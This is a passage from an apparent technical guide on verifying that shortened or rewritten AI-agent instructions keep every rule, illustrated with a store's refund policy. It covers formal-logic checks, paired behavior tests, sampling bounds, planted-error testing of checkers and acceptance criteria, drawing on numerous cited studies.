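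Comparing several independent translations can also catch errors, unless the same error appears in all of them. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe an Amazon Web Services product that checks chatbot answers against a company's policy. Requiring three translations of each answer to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 in 1,689 decisions, but it also reduced the share of valid answers that the system confirmed from 28% to 15%.

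This system also mishandled exceptions that appeared far from the rule they modified. An airline's refund policy began with a rule that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, and listed the exceptions much later. The translation kept the first rule without its exceptions. When someone asked about a passenger whom the airline had refused to let board, that rule contradicted a later one that granted a refund. The contradiction revealed the error, which would have stayed hidden if the translation had also dropped the later rule.

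After people spent several hours correcting the formal-logic version of the airline's policy, the system confirmed 20 of 44 valid answers, up from 11, and wrongly approved none of the 18 invalid ones, down from two. The store would need to correct the formulas for its original policy only once, and could then compare every later version with them.

### What the variable list can hide

The three variables used above for Rule 1 can hide important changes to the rule. If a rewrite changed "$100" to "$1,000", a translator could still represent the limit as C, "cost within limit", and the solver would find no difference. The list of variables should instead include the cost as a number, so that the limits appear in the formulas. Similarly, a single variable for "within 30 days" can't distinguish 30 days after delivery from 30 days after purchase.

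The one fault VERIMED missed in the end-to-end test was of this kind. The altered requirement changed a value, but its formula, written with the 85 available variables, was equivalent to the original formula. Missing concepts can be a widespread problem. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which compares several candidate formulas for the same requirement, identifies gaps in the list of basic facts as the main obstacle to formalizing driving law.

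Too many variables cause the opposite error. If the original says "final sale", the rewrite says "non-returnable", and each term gets its own variable, equivalent rules will look different. An and colleagues' system reduces this problem by combining variables whose descriptions have similar meanings, but it could also combine variables that should stay separate, such as "date of purchase" and "date of delivery".

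The solver may also need background facts. Suppose it compares a duty to refund orders returned within 14 days of delivery with one that counts the 14 days from purchase. Without the fact that delivery never comes before purchase, the solver can show a difference using an impossible order, delivered a week before the customer bought it. A false background fact is worse because it can hide a real difference. If the solver were given as fact that no final-sale item costs $100 or less, it would report that the summary without the exception is equivalent to Rule 1.

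Some formal languages can't express the distinction. Habib and colleagues' system records each rule's conditions and whether it uses "must", "should" or "may", but the language it uses to export the finished policy can't express either, so the export keeps them as comments. A program that compared two exported policies would ignore the comments and could miss a lost condition. To avoid granting too much access, the researchers also tested an export that leaves out every conditional permission, which blocks the requests those permissions cover even when the condition holds.

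### Rules that resist translation

Rules that depend on judgment are the hardest to compare. Suppose a rule says "Agents may refund late returns if the customer has a good reason", and a rewrite changes "a good reason" to "a medical emergency". A solver can treat each phrase as a yes-or-no variable, but it can't determine how the two are related. If a manager judges that every medical emergency is a good reason and adds that as a fact, the solver can deduce that the new permission is narrower.

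Rules about time are also difficult to formalize. VERIMED's formulas describe the machine at one moment, so they can only approximate a requirement that a pump stop and remain stopped. Temporal logic can express the order of events, but language models often make errors when translating permissions and exceptions into it.

An and colleagues also list tables of numbers, cross-references and unstated assumptions as obstacles. Amrollahi and colleagues' system translates one rule at a time, so it can miss a definition or exception in another section. If the store's policy says "Agents may refund eligible orders" and defines "eligible" on page 5, the store should translate the rule and its definition together.

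## Testing behavior and deciding whether to accept the rewrite

A rewrite can pass every comparison of wording and logic and still change what agents do, for example by moving a rule from the top of the page to the middle of a long list. The last check is therefore a paired test, in which the same agent faces the same situations with the old text and with the new text, and the store compares its actions.

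### Setting up a paired test

Everything except the text has to stay the same, including the model, its settings and its tools. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) describes a protocol that fixes all of these before the test. The protocol also records a hash, a short code computed from each prompt, which would reveal an accidental edit.

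The data must also stay the same between tests. Vashisht, Hu and Yang (2026), in *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents*, tested an assistant that the delivery company DoorDash provides to merchants. The right answer to a sales question changes daily, so they froze the data or set the clock back for each test. When the assistant changed something, they graded the resulting records instead of its message. The store should likewise check whether the agent issued a refund instead of relying on its reply to the customer.

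A tester can run an agent from a saved state partway through a long task, as in Chu's same-snapshot replay. In one such test, described in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents working from an updated summary made about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 first steps than agents with the full recent history.

A third run, with no policy, is useful, as in ConPACT's compliance measure. If the agent sends the final-sale jacket to a manager even without a policy, that case can't show whether the new text has lost the exception.

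### Cases in which each condition decides the outcome

Safety-critical software for commercial aircraft must be tested to a standard called modified condition/decision coverage, which covers decisions that depend on several conditions (Hayhurst and Veerhusen, *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*). The tests must show, among other things, that each condition can change the outcome by itself. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) teaches the method at length. Many developers in a survey called the requirement difficult and extremely expensive, but a rule whose conditions are joined by "and" needs only one more test case than it has conditions.

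Rule 1 needs four cases. None of these customers are in the EU.

| What the case tests | Cost | Delivered | Final sale | May the agent refund without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 | 10 days ago | No | Yes |
| Price limit | $140 | 10 days ago | No | No |
| Time limit | $60 | 45 days ago | No | No |
| Exception | $60 | 10 days ago | Yes | No |

Each of the last three cases differs from the first in one respect. A $140 final-sale order would be a poor test of the exception, because the price limit already rules it out.

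Two more cases, at exactly $100 and at $101, would catch a change from "at most $100" to "less than $100" or "about $100". Testing for a change from "must" to "may" requires a case in which the agent has a reason not to do what the rule says. Suppose an EU customer returns a coat on day ten and is rude to the agent. The agent could refuse the refund if the new text says "may", but not if it still says "must".

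Software can write some of these test cases. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from a prompt and write tests for each one. On 22 prompts and four models, its tests exposed more rule-breaking outputs than a simpler generator's tests did. To test a rewrite, the tool should extract the rules from the *old* text, because if the rewrite dropped an exception, rules extracted from the new text would omit it and no test would cover it. The extracted list is also a rewrite and may lose details, so someone should compare it with the original.

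### How many runs each case needs

An agent can act differently each time it runs the same scenario, so one run per scenario isn't enough. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive, meaning the test needs more runs. Detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop. Fifty scenarios would then take 5,000 runs, which could cost $25,000 to $75,000 with an expensive agent. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping each test as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%.

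Well-chosen cases need fewer runs, because losing a condition can greatly change behavior in the cases it decides. For example, Chen measured an overall violation rate of 30% after compaction. If an agent breaks a lost rule at that rate, ten runs of a case the rule decides have a 97% chance of showing at least one violation (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

### Why ordinary task success is a poor test

The store could instead give the agent a sample of real requests and count how many it handles correctly. Suppose one request in 200 concerns a cheap, recent, final-sale order. A sample of 100 requests then has a 61% chance of containing none. If one comes up and the agent gets it wrong, the success rate falls by only one percentage point, which looks like random variation.

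A test can also be too easy to show any loss. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortens the instruction folders known as agent skills. On an outside benchmark, SkillsBench, agents completed all 87 tasks with the original skills and again with the shortened ones. But they also completed 86 with no skill, so the perfect result gives almost no information about what the shortening removed.

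Task success is a better measure when many of the test cases fall under the exceptions. *SkillZip Pro* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shortened the instructions of a content-moderation service and tested them on 100 real cases, half of them harmless. With the original instructions, the service was 88% accurate. Two versions shortened without special protection for rules removed 71% and 76% of the text, and accuracy fell to 70% and 62%. The service wrongly flagged 10 of the 50 harmless items with the original instructions, and 29 and 35 with the shortened ones. It missed between one and three violations in each test.

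Most of the lost content was exemptions, such as those for authorized sellers, so a test of only violations would have shown almost no change.

### The case for shortening

Some instructions really are redundant. Gao and colleagues classified about 15,000 passages from 90 skills and found that only 38.5% were rules the agent had to act on. Most of the rest was background, examples or templates. Their system keeps the rules in the main file and moves the other material to files that the agent can open when needed. Two gates check the result:

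1. A language model checks whether the new version preserves the key content of each type, such as rules or examples. If a type fails, the system restores its original text.
2. An agent attempts five tasks with no skill, with the original and with the shortened version. If the shortened version does worse on any task, the system identifies the material that the agent lacked and puts it back in the main file in its original wording. It repeats this at most twice.

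Across 600 skills, the main files became 39% shorter on average. The average task score was 0.742 with the shortened skills, 0.722 with the originals and 0.684 with none. Gao and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text had distracted the agents. For 86% of skills, the shortened version did at least as well as the original. Gao and colleagues attribute only a third of the failures among the rest, 4.7% of all skills, to real losses from shortening.

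The 86% may be too high because the same tasks guided the repairs and measured the result. The real losses often involved an example that also served as a rule. If the store's handbook mentioned the final-sale exception only in a story about an agent who asked a manager before refunding a clearance jacket, a model might classify the exception as an example and move it out of sight.

Gao and colleagues also shortened the descriptions that agents use to decide which skill to open. For 284 of the 600 skills, a description that had passed a simulated test did not work reliably in the real agent software, so the system restored some or all of the original. The store should therefore run its final tests in the software its agents use.

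Other studies also found text that could be removed. *SkillZip* (2026) reports shortening skills by 31.2% on average without a systematic loss of performance. Bai and colleagues' later system, which protected exemptions and output formats, removed 38% of the moderation instructions. Its accuracy was 89%, compared with 91% and 92% for the original instructions in the same sessions.

Vashisht and colleagues made smaller cuts. They shortened the DoorDash assistant's 36,336-token instructions separately for three models, using an optimizer, a program that repeatedly edits a prompt and tests the result. They ran the old and new versions five times each on 196 cases that the optimizer had not used.

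| Model | Reduction in length | Change in score (0 to 1 scale) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | +0.118 | +0.073 to +0.164 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.4% | +0.016 | −0.001 to +0.035 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | +0.006 | −0.007 to +0.021 |

Performance clearly improved for Claude and did not measurably change for the other two. One harmless edit combined two instructions, one banning text lists and the other banning text lists and tables, into a single ban on both.

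#### A deleted rule that passed two checks

The optimizer also deleted a section telling the assistant when to include a store's identification number in a sales query and when to leave it out. One check compared scores on a sample of cases, but it passed a later version because none of the sampled cases needed the rule. Another check looked for the rule's text and passed the same version because it found a similar instruction elsewhere. A broader test showed that the score for sales questions had fallen from 0.90 to 0.00.

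The text check treated the two passages as duplicates, but the assistant evidently needed the removed one. To prevent this, Vashisht and colleagues check every version against each mandatory rule separately. A version that violates any of these rules scores zero, no matter how short it is or how well it does otherwise.

### Whether shorter instructions save money

Shortening a skill can make the agent do more work. *What Should a Skill Remember?* (Xing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rewrites that kept different kinds of detail. The table shows results on 20 held-out tasks, as percentages of the results with the original skills.

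| What the rewrite kept | Skill length | Tokens the agent used | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and tool details | 60% | 96% | 97% |
| Rules and formulas | 65% | 94% | 68% |
| Steps and checks | 58% | 114% | 90% |
| Whichever kind a program chose for the task | 62% | 94% | 101% |

The shortest rewrites made agents use the most tokens. The rewrites that focused on rules and formulas had the lowest scores, so keeping the rules isn't enough if agents lose the details they need to follow them. Choosing a strategy for each task reduced total token use by 7.0% without lowering the score. The system also found and restored important details that a rewrite had dropped. Without this repair, the score fell from 101% to 95%. Xing and colleagues warn that shortening can remove "do not" rules and recommend human review where mistakes would be serious.

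Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, measured the actual bill. They ran 40 SkillsBench tasks three times under each of ten conditions, for 1,200 runs in all. These are the main results for GPT-5.4-mini:

| What the agent received | Length in tokens | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 0 | 26.7% | $0.0078 |
| Original skill | 4,550 | 42.5% | $0.0062 |
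| Some of the original sentences, chosen by a program | 3,566 | 44.2% | $0.0066 |
| Model rewrite in plain text | 2,785 | 37.5% | $0.0066 |
| Model rewrite in structured sections | 2,981 | 29.2% | $0.0075 |

None of the shortened skills saved money. An agent resends its instructions to the model at every step, and providers charge much less for repeated text. In this study, 95% of the input qualified for the lower price. Xing and colleagues counted tokens without including this discount, which may explain why they found savings.

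Success rates were higher when the original sentences were kept than when a model rewrote them, but the evidence is weak. The structured rewrite's 13-point drop was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). The program also removed less text than the models did, which may have helped. Still, a store that wants a shorter policy only to reduce its AI bill should measure the saving before accepting any risk to the rules.

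### Moving a rule from the prompt into code

A prompt can also become shorter if software enforces some of its rules. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, describe a system that does this for agents with long, multistage tasks. It asks four questions before removing a rule from the prompt:

1. Can a program decide whether the agent followed the rule? It can for a $100 limit but not for "Agents must be polite."
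2. Will there be lasting evidence? An order record shows the price, but nothing may show whether an agent thought carefully.
3. Does the rule apply at a boundary between stages? The refund limit does, because software can check it just before payment.
4. Would the check preserve the full meaning of the deleted sentence?

If any answer is no, the rule stays in the prompt. For the final-sale exception, the first three answers would be yes if order records mark such items, but the fourth might be no. Agents also use the exception to tell customers what to expect, and without it in the prompt, an agent may promise a refund that the software blocks. The store could keep a short version in the prompt and have the software enforce the full rule.

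A faulty check might approve everything. StateGate looks for this by deliberately tampering with simulated evidence and confirming that each check then fails.

The evidence for the whole system comes from one security audit, in which StateGate found a hidden flaw that three other setups missed. But StateGate also gave each stage its own prompt and tools, and Huang and colleagues have not yet tested the parts separately.

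### What a sample without losses proves

Suppose the store rewrites all its policies, which contain 2,000 clauses. It checks 300 randomly chosen clauses and finds no losses. If a share *p* of the clauses were lost, the chance of drawing 300 intact ones would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the loss rate is about 1%, or 20 clauses.

That calculation assumes that the checker never misses a loss. The single-request method in Fox and colleagues' clinical-note study caught only 37% of omissions. With a checker like that, each sampled clause has a 0.37*p* chance of producing a correct report of a loss, and the equation becomes:

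(1 − 0.37*p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The upper bound rises to about 2.7%, or 54 clauses. To bring it back to 1%, the store would have to check about 810 clauses without finding a loss.

The store should also sample the clauses individually. Three hundred clauses taken from 20 complete pages would be weaker evidence, because losses often occur together.

### Measuring the checker with planted errors

The 37% comes from medical notes, so the store needs a figure for its own checker and policies. It can copy the new text, introduce known errors into the copy and count how many the checker finds. Hall and Eiers tested VERIMED's solver this way. Software engineers call this method mutation testing, and Bhardwaj adapts it to agents by making small changes to their prompts, tools, models or context. If a set of behavior tests still passes after someone deletes the final-sale exception, it needs a case that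 covers the exception.

Suppose the checker finds 80 of 100 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 71% to 87%. The cautious choice is 71%, which puts the upper bound for the 300-clause sample at about 1.4%.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A missing page is easier to notice than a "must" that became a "may", so a set of obvious errors would make the checker look better than it is. The store should also calculate the detection rate separately for each kind of error. A checker could find 80 of 100 errors overall but only 3 of the 10 lost exceptions.

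### Severity and critical clauses

Losing five instructions about greetings is less serious than losing the duty to refund EU customers, and weights can reflect this. If a critical clause counts 100 points, an ordinary one 10 and a minor one 1, losing the five greetings adds 5 points to the total loss and losing the EU duty adds 100. These totals help the store choose between two rewrites or decide which clauses to check more often.

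They are less suitable as the only condition for acceptance, because a rewrite could lose the EU duty and still pass by doing well everywhere else. Vashisht and colleagues avoid this by giving a score of zero to any version that violates a mandatory rule.

Sampling is also unsuitable for critical clauses. A sample of 300 from 2,000 has an 85% chance of leaving out any particular clause. With a checker that catches 37% of losses, the chance of detecting the loss of the EU duty would be under 6%. The store should check every critical clause after every rewrite, using a stronger method. The simplest is to copy these clauses word for word and compare them with the originals in a file-comparison program.

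The store's rules for accepting a rewrite might look like this:

| Clauses | Check | Accept the rewrite if |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: legal duties, approval limits and their exceptions | Every clause, every time: exact copy or solver comparison, plus paired behavior tests | No clause has changed without approval |
| Ordinary: record keeping, reply deadlines | Clause checklist on a random sample | The upper bound on losses, adjusted for the checker's detection rate, is below 2% |
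| Minor: greetings, formatting | Small random sample | A reviewer finds the differences acceptable |

The 2% is only an example, and the right figure depends on what a loss would cost and how much the shorter text helps.

Identifying the critical clauses can also fail. When Bai and colleagues ran a program designed for English on their Chinese moderation instructions, it marked only 7 of the 264 as required and left most of the others unprotected.

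If a rewrite fails, the store can restore the original wording of the affected clauses and rerun all the tests, including those that passed. It should keep some test cases out of the repair process and use them for the final decision, because a text repaired until it passes certain tests may still fail others. Vashisht and colleagues used 302 cases to improve their prompts, 99 to choose among versions and 196 for the final result.

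### What to keep after accepting a rewrite

The store should keep the original to settle disputes, make later versions and undo a bad rewrite. It should also keep the managers' updates in full. If an attempt to shorten an updated skill fails, Bai and colleagues' system publishes the full updated text rather than the previous short version, which would lack the update.

The record should link each new clause to its sources, including every source of a merged clause. It also needs an entry for each deleted clause. Bai and colleagues require a recorded reason for each deletion, such as the same text appearing elsewhere, and don't allow two deletions to justify each other. Otherwise, a model could delete the final-sale exception from page 2 because page 9 repeats it, then delete it from page 9 because it was on page 2.

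**A record of deliberate changes.** Each entry should give the old and new wording, the reason and the person who approved it:

| Old wording | New wording | Reason | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cost at most $100" | "Cost at most $150" | Managers raised the limit | Head of customer service |
| "Delivered within 30 days" | "Delivered in the 30 days before the refund request" | Managers confirmed this reading | Head of customer service |
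| "Unless it was final sale" | Unchanged | A proposed deletion would have weakened the rule | Not approved |

The next reviewer can then set aside the first two differences and treat any unlisted change in a rule's effect as a possible error. Whoever next tries to shorten the policy can see from the third entry that the managers want to keep the exception.
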